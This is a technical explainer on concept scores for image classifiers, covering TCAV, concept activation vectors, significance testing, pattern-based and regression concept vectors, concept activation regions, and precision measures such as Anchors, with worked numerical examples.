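# Concept scores for explaining image classifiers: how they are defined, combined and tested

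## What a concept score measures

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to a class, such as "zebra" or "melanoma". A concept score is a number that measures how much something a person can name, such as stripes or grass, matters to that output. Researchers compute these scores to check whether a classifier works as intended, for example whether a skin-cancer model responds to the lesion or to the ruler a doctor laid beside it. "Matters" has several meanings here, and much of the confusion about concept scores comes from treating them as the same.

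In this field, a concept is a visual property that a person can recognise and name. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) lists the kinds that researchers have tried: scene attributes such as "sunny", image qualities such as contrast, objects, parts such as a beak, and materials, textures and colours. A score is supposed to find out whether a concept matters to the model, but some writers settle this in advance by counting only properties that matter to the model as concepts. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) gives a safer, formal definition that does not refer to the model. It defines a concept as a function that assigns every image a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present).

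### Activations, logits and gradients

A network computes in layers, and to explain it, the analyst chooses a layer and splits the network in two there. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the best-known concept score, set up the split that most later work follows. The lower part, *f*, turns an image *x* into an activation *f*(*x*), the vector of numbers that the layer computes for that image. A layer with 7 × 7 positions and 512 channels gives a vector of 25,088 numbers. The upper part, *h*, turns the activation into logits, one raw score per class, which a last step converts into probabilities. The whole classifier is *h*(*f*(*x*)), and splitting it doesn't change how it works.

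The gradient of the "zebra" logit lists how fast that logit changes as each number in the activation changes while the others stay fixed. If the rate for one number is 3, raising that number by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.03. The gradient also gives the rate for a small step that changes several numbers at once, including a step in a direction that represents stripes. These rates apply only near the activation where the gradient was computed, so a longer step may change the logit by a quite different amount than they predict.

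An older kind of explanation, the heatmap, uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to highlight those that matter most. It shows where in the image the network responded, but the viewer has to guess what it responded to. On a zebra photo, the flank may light up because of the stripes, the black-and-white colouring or the curve of the horse-like belly. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) calls this ambiguity a fundamental problem of such methods, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) warns that guessing can leave people with a wrong idea of what the model uses. Kim and colleagues also objected that each map covers only one picture, so someone has to look through many of them to say anything about a class. They added that other researchers had found that networks with randomised weights produce maps similar to those of trained networks.

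### Where a concept comes from

A score for stripes requires a representation of stripes inside the network, usually a direction in the space of activations. One way to find it is to contrast photos of striped things with random photos, as Kim and colleagues did. Some of their experiments used only 30 pictures from a search engine. The pictures don't have to come from the training data, so a user can ask about a concept that nobody had in mind when building the model.

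Concept labels sometimes come from an existing dataset. Broden, the most common choice, combines four image datasets and has labels for more than 1,190 objects, parts, colours, scenes and textures. The images used to compute concept scores are called the probe dataset. They are typically not the model's training images, and their contents affect the scores. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same scene classifier with two different parts of Broden. Dogs came out as important for the class "corn field" with the part in which 12.0% of images contain dogs, but not with the part in which 0.5% do.

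Discovery methods find directions first and name them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A person then names each direction by looking at the images that activate it. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, did this for CLIP, a vision model trained on images paired with text. One direction responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag, so "Brazil" seems a fair name. In a second model, DINOv2, they found a direction that also responded to Brazilian pictures, but the images that activated it most were of lamps.

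Both trained and discovered directions need scrutiny, because a direction trained from examples or labels may not match its intended concept, and a discovered direction may be given the wrong name. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) observe in *Probing the Probes* that researchers often scrutinise discovered directions but rarely question the ones they trained for a concept of their own choosing.

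### One image or a whole class

A concept score can describe a single image or a whole class. *Interpreto* (2025), which describes a software library for such explanations, uses the field's usual terms, "local" and "global". The two scores can differ without either being wrong. *Best of both worlds* (2021) gives every zebra image its own score for each concept and plots the spread. Stripes and the presence of an animal pushed the model toward "zebra", and grassy backgrounds also contributed. The shape of a horse was important for some images but not indicative overall, so a class score near zero for horse shape would be accurate for zebras in general but not for those images.

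Any class score must combine many image scores into one number. The TCAV score of Kim and colleagues, for example, is the share of a class's images in which a step toward the concept raises the class's logit. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) argue in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* that such summaries are much more prone than single-image explanations to confounding, in which concepts that occur together in the data are mistaken for one another.

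### Four questions about stripes

Suppose a network labels a photo "zebra" and someone asks whether stripes matter. That could mean any of the following:

1. Can one read stripes from the activation?
2. Do stripes and the output "zebra" turn up in the same images?
3. If the activation moved a small step toward stripes, would the zebra logit rise?
4. If someone painted the stripes out of the photo, or painted stripes onto a horse, would the output change?

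The usual tool for reading a concept is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a layer's activations. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and labels the image "stripes" if the total is above zero. Training sets the weights using labelled examples, and the probe's score is its accuracy on new images. High accuracy means that the information is there, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts it, and low accuracy means that it is absent or that the probe is too simple to find it.

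Even high accuracy doesn't show that a probe detects the concept itself. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a probe for horses, collected images without horses that the probe misclassified as horses, and then trained a second probe to detect those images, using no images of horses. Across 148 concepts, probes trained this second way recognised the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. Much of an ordinary probe's accuracy therefore probably comes from whatever tends to appear with the concept. A stripes probe, for example, might rely partly on savannah backgrounds.

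Measuring co-occurrence requires only a set of labelled images and the network's outputs, not access to the network's internals. One such measure is rule precision, which here is the share of striped images that the network labels "zebra". The result depends on the images as much as on the network. Adding a few hundred images of tigers and striped shirts lowers the share, even though the network's weights stay the same.

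The question about a small step is about the gradient, and the one about painting requires an intervention. Four invented cases show how the answers differ.

| Case | Can a probe read stripes? | Do stripes go with "zebra"? | Does a small step toward stripes raise the logit? | Does erasing stripes lower it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network goes by body outline | yes | yes | no | no |
| It uses stripes, and the photo already has plenty | yes | yes | hardly | yes |
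| It goes by outline, and the "stripes" direction also points toward zebra-shaped bodies | yes | yes | yes | no |
| It uses stripes, and the test images are mostly tigers and shirts | yes | rarely | yes | yes |

A probe can read information from a network that the network does not use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid. This kind of network keeps a vector for each patch of the image and a summary vector for the whole image. To find out which vectors the network used, they copied vectors from a run on one image into a run on another and checked whether the answer changed. In the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the summary vector with over 90% accuracy, yet swapping that vector did not change the answer. Probes read the count poorly from the patches that held shapes, but swapping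 one of these could flip the answer from 1 to 2, so low probe accuracy does not prove that a network ignores the information. By the final layers, probes were over 90% accurate on these patches too, but swapping them no longer changed the answer.

Co-occurrence can also affect a number meant to measure something else. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without a certain microscope artifact, then audited it on images into which they had inserted one. The classifier cannot have learned to rely on the artifact, so the artifact's importance should be zero. But as they raised the correlation between artifact and melanoma in the audit images from 0.30 to 0.94, without changing the classifier, the artifact's share of the probe's total importance rose to as much as 12%.

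Changing a feature slightly and removing it completely can give different results because networks saturate, meaning that their output levels off as a feature grows. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) repeats a textbook case in which the output rises from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 2, but the gradient at 2 is exactly zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives numbers for a less extreme case, the curve 1 − *e*^(−5*x*). Taking the feature from 1 to 0 changes the output by about 0.993, while the gradient at 1 is about 0.034. Similarly, if a zebra photo is already full of stripes, adding more can have almost no effect on the output, even though removing them all would make the network stop predicting a zebra.

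The opposite mismatch is more worrying, because it makes an irrelevant concept look important. Goyal and colleagues made images of a single bar and trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The network still learned to ignore colour, making the same prediction for two images that differed only in the colour of the bar. Yet the TCAV score for colour was 1.0, the highest possible. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation between colour and class caused the misleading score. This can happen, for example, if the direction fitted to "green" partly represents "vertical". Rane and colleagues describe such a case in a dataset of celebrity faces, where beards and neckties appear almost only on men and the directions for "beard" and "necktie" nearly coincide.

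Researchers disagree about what gradient-based scores can show. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, distinguish whether a network encodes a concept from whether it uses the concept, and they use the gradient to answer the second question. Stevens and colleagues class TCAV with the correlational methods, which cannot show that a concept drives a decision. Both views are partly right. The gradient is a fact about the network's computation, not about which things appear together in photos. However, it is measured along a direction that comes from a classifier trained on photos, so any correlation in those photos can affect the direction.

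Intervening on a concept avoids much of this but creates other problems. Goyal and colleagues define a concept's causal effect as the average difference in the output between images with the concept and images without it, everything else being equal. This is easy to arrange for coloured bars, but photographs have to be edited. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) includes dalmatians without their spots, where little else seems to have changed. It also includes beer glasses from which the edit has removed the bubbles, the glass and the beer, and there it is hard to say what "everything else being equal" means. Stevens and colleagues change the activation instead, turning down one discovered direction and running the rest of the network. This tests the direction exactly, but it tests the concept only to the extent that the direction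 represents it.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an essay about language-processing models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. "Stripes" is a highly plausible explanation of why a network classifies an image as "zebra", but readers would accept it just as readily if the network relied on body outline. "Grass" looks like a mistake, but it could be the faithful explanation if the network relies on the background.

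They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People work better with this system because the highlighted punctuation warns them that the model may be wrong, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides. Better user performance therefore isn't evidence that an explanation is faithful. Users' approval isn't evidence either, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need one.

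*FACE* (2025) counts a concept explanation as faithful if the concepts it highlights are the ones the model uses. It tests this by deleting the top-ranked concepts from the activation and measuring how far the model's accuracy drops. By that standard, a probe's accuracy can correctly show what can be read from a layer without faithfully explaining the prediction.

The same objection applies to discovered concepts, because a row of similar-looking pictures is persuasive. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained autoencoders for CLIP with copies that have random weights. Some trained features showed a single concept more clearly, mostly in two of the four layers. In the other two layers, many features stayed ambiguous, and the difference from the random copies was not always sharp.

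Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation. An explanation approximates the model and loses information, so a critic can always find an input on which the two differ. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. A stripes score might be faithful for photos of zebras on the savannah but not for zebras in a children's book.

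## Influence scores: does a step toward the concept raise the class?

The TCAV score (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) is the usual measure of the effect of a small step toward stripes. Kim and colleagues wanted a test that works on a trained network, handles any concept a user can illustrate with pictures, and gives one number for a whole class.

### Computing a TCAV score

For stripes and the class "zebra", the analyst does the following:

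1. Collect images that show the concept, such as photos of striped objects, and a set of random images.
2. Choose a layer and record its activation for every image in both sets.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. Its decision boundary is a hyperplane, the many-dimensional version of a line that divides a plane.
4. Take the vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the striped side, and scale it to length 1. This is the concept activation vector, or CAV. Apart from the scaling, its entries are the classifier's weights.
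5. For each zebra image, compute the gradient of the zebra logit at the image's activation, and take its dot product with the CAV (multiply the matching entries and add up the results). This is the image's concept sensitivity.
6. Divide the number of zebra images with a positive sensitivity by the number of all zebra images.

The sensitivity of image *x* is *S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*, where *h* is the zebra logit as a function of the activation *f*(*x*), ∇*h* is its gradient and *v* is the CAV. Suppose a layer outputs only two numbers, the gradient is (3, −1) and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity is 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1.0, so a step of length 0.01 along the CAV raises the logit by about 0.01. If 90 of 100 zebra images have a positive sensitivity, the TCAV score is 0.9.

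The step changes the activation without changing the image, and the procedure doesn't check whether a real photo could produce the new activation. A higher logit also doesn't guarantee a higher probability. If the step raises the zebra logit by 0.1 and the tiger logit by 0.3, the sensitivity for "zebra" is positive, but the probability of "tiger" rises relative to that of "zebra".

Kim and colleagues first checked that their CAVs stood for the intended concepts. When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" CAV, the top three were pinstripes. They then scored two widely used image classifiers. As expected, red mattered for "fire engine" and stripes for "zebra", but "female" also mattered for "apron". In a controlled test with captions written into the images, the scores tracked which cue the network relied on.

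### The significance test

Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even two random ones. To guard against meaningless directions, Kim and colleagues retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random images each time. They apply a two-sided *t*-test to the TCAV scores and keep the concept only if the mean differs significantly from 0.5. In one layer, the test removed a "dotted" concept that had scored high for "zebra".

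If both sets are random, the scores average 0.5 over many pairs because swapping the sets reverses the CAV. This flips the sign of every sensitivity, so a score of 0.8, for example, becomes 0.2.

A concept can pass the test even if its effect is small. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean of 500 scores has a standard error of about 0.0045, so a mean of 0.52 passes easily. The test also can't detect a bad set of concept images, such as striped photos that all show savannahs, because only the random images change between runs.

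Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, tried the test on pairs of concept and class that ought to be unrelated, such as colour for "apron" and texture for "great white shark". The *t*-test found a significant effect every time. They replaced it with a permutation test, which shuffles the labels "concept" and "not concept" among the images, trains CAVs on the shuffled sets and counts how often these score at least as far from neutral as the real CAV. After correction for multiple tests, the permutation test found no significant effects. They explain that scores from shuffled labels do not follow a normal distribution and that the *t*-test underestimates their spread. However, the pairs may not be unrelated, because nobody knows whether the network uses colour to recognise aprons.

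A "significant" TCAV score may come from different tests in different papers. *Best of both worlds* notes that the code Kim and colleagues released compares a concept's scores with those of random CAVs, not with the fixed value of 0.5 that their paper describes.

### Relative CAVs

Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have CAVs that point in similar directions. To tell them apart, Kim and colleagues trained the classifier on one concept against the other instead of random images. For stripes, they used dotted and meshed textures as the contrast. Many of their results rely on these relative CAVs.

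A relative score compares two concepts, so it has to be read differently. Swapping the concepts reverses the vector, so if stripes score 0.9 against dots, dots score 0.1 against stripes (as long as no sensitivity is exactly zero). The 0.9 means moving away from dots and toward stripes raises the zebra logit in 90% of the images. That could happen because stripes raise the logit or because dots lower it. Both textures could also lower it, as long as dots lower it more.

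### What counting signs discards

Suppose five zebra images have sensitivities of +0.01, +0.02, +0.01, +0.03 and −2.0. Four of the five are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8, which looks like strong support for the concept. But the mean is −0.386, because the concept barely raises the "zebra" score for four images and greatly lowers it for the fifth.

Kim and colleagues chose signs because the result is easy to interpret, and they mention that one could use magnitudes instead. *Best of both worlds* adds that sensitivities have no known scale, which makes their raw values hard to compare. The mean is also a poor summary here because it reflects one image out of five. Listing or plotting the sensitivities avoids both problems.

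The score counts positive sensitivities regardless of their size, so it doesn't measure the strength of a concept's effect, though readers can easily think it does. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) interprets a low score as "a strong negative effect", but a thousand sensitivities of −0.001 give a score of 0, just as a thousand of −2 do. Schnoor and colleagues point out that a thousand sensitivities of exactly zero also give a score of 0. Their variant replaces the count with a smooth curve, mainly to reduce the effect of sampling noise. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, give the example of "grass" and "dimples", which could have identical scores for "golf ball" even if one contributed far more to the prediction.

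*Best of both worlds* shows the problem in a network trained to tell horizontal from vertical bars. This time colour and orientation were independent in the data, and colour was of no use for the task. The sensitivities for colour were smaller than those for orientation, but colour still passed the significance test in two of three layers.

Near the end of a network, the score loses even more information. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove in *E-TCAV* that if the logit is a weighted sum of the layer's numbers plus a constant, the TCAV score of any single CAV is exactly 0 or 1. The gradient of a weighted sum is its list of weights *w*, so the sensitivity *w* · *v* is the same for every image, and either all images count as positive or none do. Many image classifiers meet this condition because they average their last feature maps over all positions and compute the logits as weighted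 sums of those averages.

A score between 0 and 1 at such a layer can only come from averaging over several CAVs. Aslam and colleagues trained 30 CAVs at the last layer before one network's averaging step. For "necktie" in the class of people without blond hair, they report a mean score of 0.533 with a standard deviation of 0.507. Sixteen scores of 1 and fourteen of 0 give exactly these figures. Each CAV gave the same sign for all images, but the sign differed between CAVs, so the mean does not show that neckties help in about half of the images.

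### The direction that separates and the direction that represents

A linear classifier finds a direction that separates striped from plain images. Measuring sensitivity requires the direction in which an activation moves when an image gains stripes, which can be different.

Suppose a layer outputs two numbers. Stripes raise the first by 1 and don't change the second. Lighting, which is unrelated to stripes, shifts both by the same amount.

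| Image | First number | Second number | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped, bright | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Striped, dark | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Plain, bright | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Plain, dark | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The first number alone can't separate the two groups, because it is higher for the bright plain image than for the dark striped one. Subtracting the second number cancels the lighting and separates them perfectly. A support vector machine, the linear classifier that leaves the widest gap between the groups, therefore has weights proportional to (1, −1). Scaling them to length 1 gives the CAV (0.71, −0.71). But adding stripes never lowers the second number. The average activation is (1, 0) for striped images and (0, 0) for plain ones, so the difference of means, (1, 0), is the direction that represents stripes.

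Suppose the network also has a class "bat", whose logit is minus the second number, so darker images score higher. The logit's gradient is (0, −1) everywhere, so stripes have no effect on it. The classifier's CAV nevertheless gives a sensitivity of 0.71 for every image, and therefore a TCAV score of 1.0, the highest possible. The difference of means correctly gives a sensitivity of zero.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, prove that classifiers tilt away from correlated noise in this way. They also built a two-dimensional model that ignores a concept, then rotated the direction of the noise. The measured sensitivity rose and fell with the angle of the noise when they used classifier CAVs, but stayed at zero when they used the difference of means. They conclude that the usual CAVs can produce "arbitrary TCAV scores".

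Their replacement, the Pattern-CAV, reverses the regression. Where a classifier predicts the concept label from the activation, a separate regression now predicts each number in the activation from the label, and the slopes become the entries of the Pattern-CAV. Each slope is the covariance of that number with the label, divided by the variance of the label. For yes-or-no labels, the Pattern-CAV equals the difference of means.

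The two kinds of CAV also depend differently on the scale of the activations. If one number in the layer becomes 1,000 times larger, stripes change it by 1,000 times as much, and its entry in the Pattern-CAV grows by the same factor. Its weight in a logistic regression without a penalty shrinks by a factor of 1,000, because the smaller weight gives the same prediction.

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, call the separating direction the "decoding direction" and the representing direction the "encoding direction". In their account, the decoding direction shows where in an image the concept is present, and the encoding direction shows how the prediction responds to more or less of it. A good decoding direction is perpendicular to the noise, as (1, −1) is to the lighting direction (1, 1) in the example.

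To test this in real networks, Pahde and colleagues compared versions of the same image with and without a concept. They inserted timestamps into skin-lesion photos, brightened X-rays of hands and swapped parts of computer-generated birds, and measured how each change moved the activation. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image classifier, the Pattern-CAV was closer to the measured change than a support vector machine's CAV was. The support vector machine better separated the images with the concept from those without it, which is what it is optimised to do.

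Whether pattern-CAVs improved TCAV scores depended on the network. In the bird data, a single part defines each class, so the network has to use that part and the score should be as far from 0.5 as possible. Pattern-CAVs achieved this in VGG16 and a second network, but classifier CAVs did not. In a third network, every kind of CAV achieved it.

The difference of means has become a common choice. *ConEx* (2026) uses it because it is less sensitive to perturbations. But averaging cancels only noise that is unrelated to the concept label. If the dark striped image in the table were another bright one, the striped average would be (3, 2), and the difference of means would mostly represent lighting. A support vector machine would still find the correct direction, (1, 0). Aslam and colleagues also recommend support vector machines for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photos in 1,000 classes,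 because the scores from the difference of means agreed less well between layers there.

Choosing the example images carefully helps with either kind of CAV. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) advises taking the images with and without the concept from the same class, so that the direction doesn't pick up differences between classes. This is difficult for a concept like stripes on zebras, because zebras without stripes are hard to find.

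### Why a small step can mislead

Even when the direction is right, the gradient measures only the effect of a very small step, and saturation can bring it close to zero for a concept that matters. *Best of both worlds* adds that a positive sensitivity can mean the prediction rises from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9.

The sign can also be wrong. Suppose the zebra logit is 10 − 5(*s* − 1)², where *s* is the amount of stripes. The logit peaks at *s* = 1, a natural amount. A zebra photo with slightly more stripes, *s* = 1.2, has a logit of 9.8 and a sensitivity of −2. Without any stripes, its logit would be 5. If all zebra photos were like this one, the TCAV score for stripes would be 0, even though the stripes add 4.8 to the logit.

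One remedy is to take a longer step. Pfau and colleagues move the activation a fixed distance along the CAV, run the rest of the network and record the change in the class's probability. They compared this measure with the gradient on images of lymph-node tissue. In the training images, they had raised the contrast of the cancerous tissue so that the network would learn to use contrast. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and recorded the actual change in the prediction.

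The longer step's ranking of the images matched their ranking by this real effect with a Kendall's tau of 0.85 (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation). The gradient's ranking scored −0.09, no better than chance. Both methods measure along a CAV, so the direction probably doesn't explain the difference. Pfau and colleagues attribute it to the gradient's straight-line approximation, which seems right, although gradients in very deep networks are also noisy, as *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) notes. Kim and colleagues designed TCAV for classes, not single images, but the class score is a count of these same sensitivities.

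With a longer step, the analyst has to choose the length, and a very long step may end at an activation that no image produces. Pfau and colleagues still score a whole class by counting signs, so their score accounts for curvature but discards magnitude.

### Visual-TCAV: making size count

Another remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over many small steps from a baseline that stands for "no information" to the actual activation. Multiplying the average gradient for each number in the activation by its total change along the path gives that number's contribution, and the contributions add up to the total change in the logit. For the saturated curve in the first section, this gives the whole rise, even though the gradient at the end of the path is close to zero.

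De Santis and colleagues built Visual-TCAV on this idea. They compute a CAV as a difference of means and average it over all positions, so that each feature map (the grid of values that one channel produces) gets one weight for the concept. The weighted sum of the feature maps shows where in the image the network detects the concept. They then compute integrated gradients from all-zero feature maps to the real ones, in 300 steps. The concept's attribution is the sum of the resulting contributions, weighted by how strongly each feature map is associated with the concept and restricted to the places where the concept appears. The score for a class is the average attribution over many images.

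This gives a score for a single prediction, which can explain a mistake. For example, one network labelled an ox a dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit.

To test whether size matters in practice, they trained five networks to recognise cucumbers, taxis and zebras. Depending on the network, 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images carried a coloured tag with the initial of the class. The more tagged images a network's training data contained, the more often it misclassified images with the wrong tags, and the attributions for cucumbers and for the taxi tag changed accordingly. The TCAV scores for the cucumbers, taxis and zebras themselves stayed much the same in all networks except the one trained with 100% tags.

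TCAV was right that the first four networks responded to the objects, since they still classified at least 95% of images without tags correctly. But its scores didn't show how much the objects counted when a tag was present.

For networks with more than two classes, Visual-TCAV keeps only positive contributions, so it can't show that a concept lowers a class's score. The contributions of all the numbers in a layer add up to a known total, but the contributions of concepts don't, because concepts can overlap. If "striped" accounts for 40% of a logit and "black and white" for another 40%, the two may largely be the same 40%. The result also depends on the all-zero baseline.

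*Best of both worlds* combines CAVs with integrated gradients in a similar way and tries several baselines, including the image's own activation moved back along the CAV. With that baseline, the integral equals the output at the real activation minus the output at the moved one. This difference is easy to interpret, but someone still has to choose how far back to move the activation.

### Regression concept vectors: concepts that come in degrees

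A CAV needs images with the concept and images without it, but some concepts are quantities that vary between images rather than being present or absent. One example is the size of cell nuclei, which pathologists consider, along with shape and texture, when grading breast cancer. In *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018) measure the concept in each image and fit a linear regression that predicts the measurement from the activation. The regression's weights form the concept vector, and the sensitivity is again the dot product of this vector with the gradient, here of the predicted probability of a tumour.

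A score called *Br* replaces the sign count as the summary over many images. It equals *R*² × (mean sensitivity ÷ standard deviation of the sensitivities), where *R*² is the share of the variation in the measurement that the regression explains. A concept that the layer hardly represents gets a score near zero because its *R*² is low. The scores are then rescaled so that the largest in magnitude is 1 or −1.

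In a breast-tissue classifier, a texture measure called contrast had a TCAV score of 0.75 and a *Br* of 0.25. Another, called correlation, pushed predictions toward "no tumour", with a TCAV score of 0.1 and a *Br* of −1. The regression for a third measure, the Euler coefficient, was so unstable that its vector was effectively random. It still passed the significance test for TCAV but failed the one for *Br*.

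*Br* reflects the relative sizes of the sensitivities but not their overall scale. For the five sensitivities in the earlier example, the mean divided by the standard deviation is about −0.48, so the large negative value now counts. But doubling all five leaves this ratio unchanged, because the mean and the standard deviation both double. *Br* measures how consistent the effect is across images, which can be high even when the effect is tiny.

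Like a classifier, the regression predicts the concept from the activation, so correlated noise can tilt its direction in the same way. The Pattern-CAV formula works for measurements as well as yes-or-no labels and would be a natural replacement. Pahde and colleagues leave concepts beyond yes-or-no labels to future research.

### Concept activation regions: when no single direction fits

All these methods assume that a concept corresponds to one direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that training gives a network no incentive to arrange its activations that way, since it rewards separating classes, not concepts. Their example is a classifier for tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Suppose the layer places tigers around (1, 1), zebras around (−1, −1), lions around (1, −1) and cows around (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one of these groups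 from the rest, so the network can classify all four animals. But no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. The difference of means fails too, because the striped and plain groups both average (0, 0).

They instead represent a concept by a region. A kernel, a function that is large for nearby activations and small for distant ones, measures how close an activation is to the examples with the concept and to those without it. The region consists roughly of the activations closer to the examples with the concept. In practice, a support vector machine that uses the kernel determines the region's boundary, which can therefore be curved. In the example, the region for stripes would consist of two separate patches, one around the tigers and one around the zebras.

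The matching class score, TCAR, is the share of a class's images whose activations lie inside the region. Like the TCAV score, it runs from 0 to 1, but it doesn't involve the gradient. A network that recognises zebras only by outline could therefore place all of them in the stripes region and get a TCAR score of 1. Crabbé and van der Schaar found that TCAR scores match human annotations of concepts better than TCAV scores do. This is good evidence that the regions detect concepts, but not that the network uses those concepts to classify images.

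## Precision scores: how often a concept goes with a prediction and is really there

Influence scores estimate what a change in a concept would do to the output. Precision scores count what already happens across a set of images. Two different counts share the name:

- Rule precision is the share of images satisfying a condition, such as "contains grass", for which the model gives a stated prediction, such as "cow".
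- Label precision is the share of images on which a grass detector fires that really show grass.

Rule precision describes the classifier's output. Label precision describes whether a detector responds to the concept it is named after, and does not depend on the classifier's output. Many papers write only "precision", so the reader has to check what was counted.

### Rules that hold a prediction in place

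*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains a single prediction with a rule that is "sufficient" for it near that input, meaning that while the rule holds, the model nearly always makes the same prediction, even if the rest of the input changes. In a user study, people who saw such rules predicted the model's behaviour on new inputs more precisely and with less effort than people who saw linear explanations or none.

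For an image, the rule is a set of superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) that must stay as they are. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MAnchors*, give the formal definitions. Let *x* be the original image, *M* the model, *r* the rule and *z* a randomly altered version of *x*:

- Precision(*r*) = the probability that *M*(*z*) = *M*(*x*), given that *z* satisfies *r*
- Coverage(*r*) = the probability that *z* satisfies *r*

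A rule that fixes every superpixel has a precision of 1, because only the original image satisfies it, but it explains nothing. Anchors therefore looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those that reach a chosen precision, such as 0.95, at a chosen confidence level. The search starts with an empty rule and adds one superpixel at a time. As the rule grows, precision tends to rise and coverage falls. The search estimates each candidate's precision by running the model on many altered images, and can take several hours for one input.

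*Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a forerunner of Anchors, tested a classifier on versions of a zebra photo that kept a few superpixels and replaced the others with parts of a random image. The classifier still predicted "zebra" about 95% of the time. The composites look nothing like real photos, so the 95% describes the model's behaviour on images it would never normally receive.

Coverage here also describes only altered versions of a single photo. If each superpixel has an even chance of being replaced, any rule that requires three of them to be kept has a coverage of 1/8. Strictly, the rule fits no other zebra photo, because it refers to particular pixels. When Yu and colleagues tried to save time by reusing rules, a rule about one cat's ears didn't apply to the next cat until they swapped the rule's superpixels for the most similar ones in the new photo.

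### From superpixels to concepts

A condition such as "has pointed ears" applies to both cats without any swapping. For a concept *c* and a prediction *y*, the definitions become simple counts over a dataset:

- Rule precision = (images with *c* for which the model predicts *y*) ÷ (images with *c*)
- Coverage = (images with *c*) ÷ (all images)

The precision formulas for Anchors and for counting over a dataset look the same, but the two methods treat the rest of the image differently. Anchors replaces it at random, so high precision means that the fixed part is enough by itself to produce the prediction, at least on those composites. Counting over a dataset leaves the rest of each photo unchanged, so grass appears with cows, fences and daylight, any of which could be responsible for the prediction. Showing that a concept is sufficient requires an intervention, as in the search for smallest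 sufficient concept sets.

A dataset count should also be compared with a baseline. A rule precision of 0.90 for grass is unremarkable if the model predicts "cow" for 90% of all images, but notable if it predicts "cow" for 15% of the images without grass.

### Where precision and influence part

Suppose grass appears in 200 test images and the model predicts "cow" for 180 of them. If we edit the grass out of all 200, the model still predicts "cow" for 178. Horns also appear in 200 images, many of goats and antelopes, and the model predicts "cow" for 60 of them. If we edit the horns out, that number drops to 10.

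| Concept | Images | "Cow" before removal | "Cow" after removal | Rule precision | Effect of the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 200 | 180 | 178 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Horns | 200 | 60 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Precision ranks grass first, while the effect ranks horns first by a wide margin. The model in this example recognises cows by their bodies, but grass often appears with them because people tend to photograph cows in pastures. Grass is still the better clue for guessing the model's output on a new farm photo, though it would be a very poor one on photos of golf courses.

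The effect can't exceed the rule precision, because it equals the precision minus the rate after removal, and that rate can't be below 0. A concept with a precision of 0.02 can therefore raise the rate of "cow" predictions by at most 0.02 on the images that contain it. High precision doesn't guarantee a large effect, as the grass example shows. The effect is also a net figure. A fall from 180 to 178 "cow" predictions could mean that two images lost the label, or that twelve lost it and ten others gained it.

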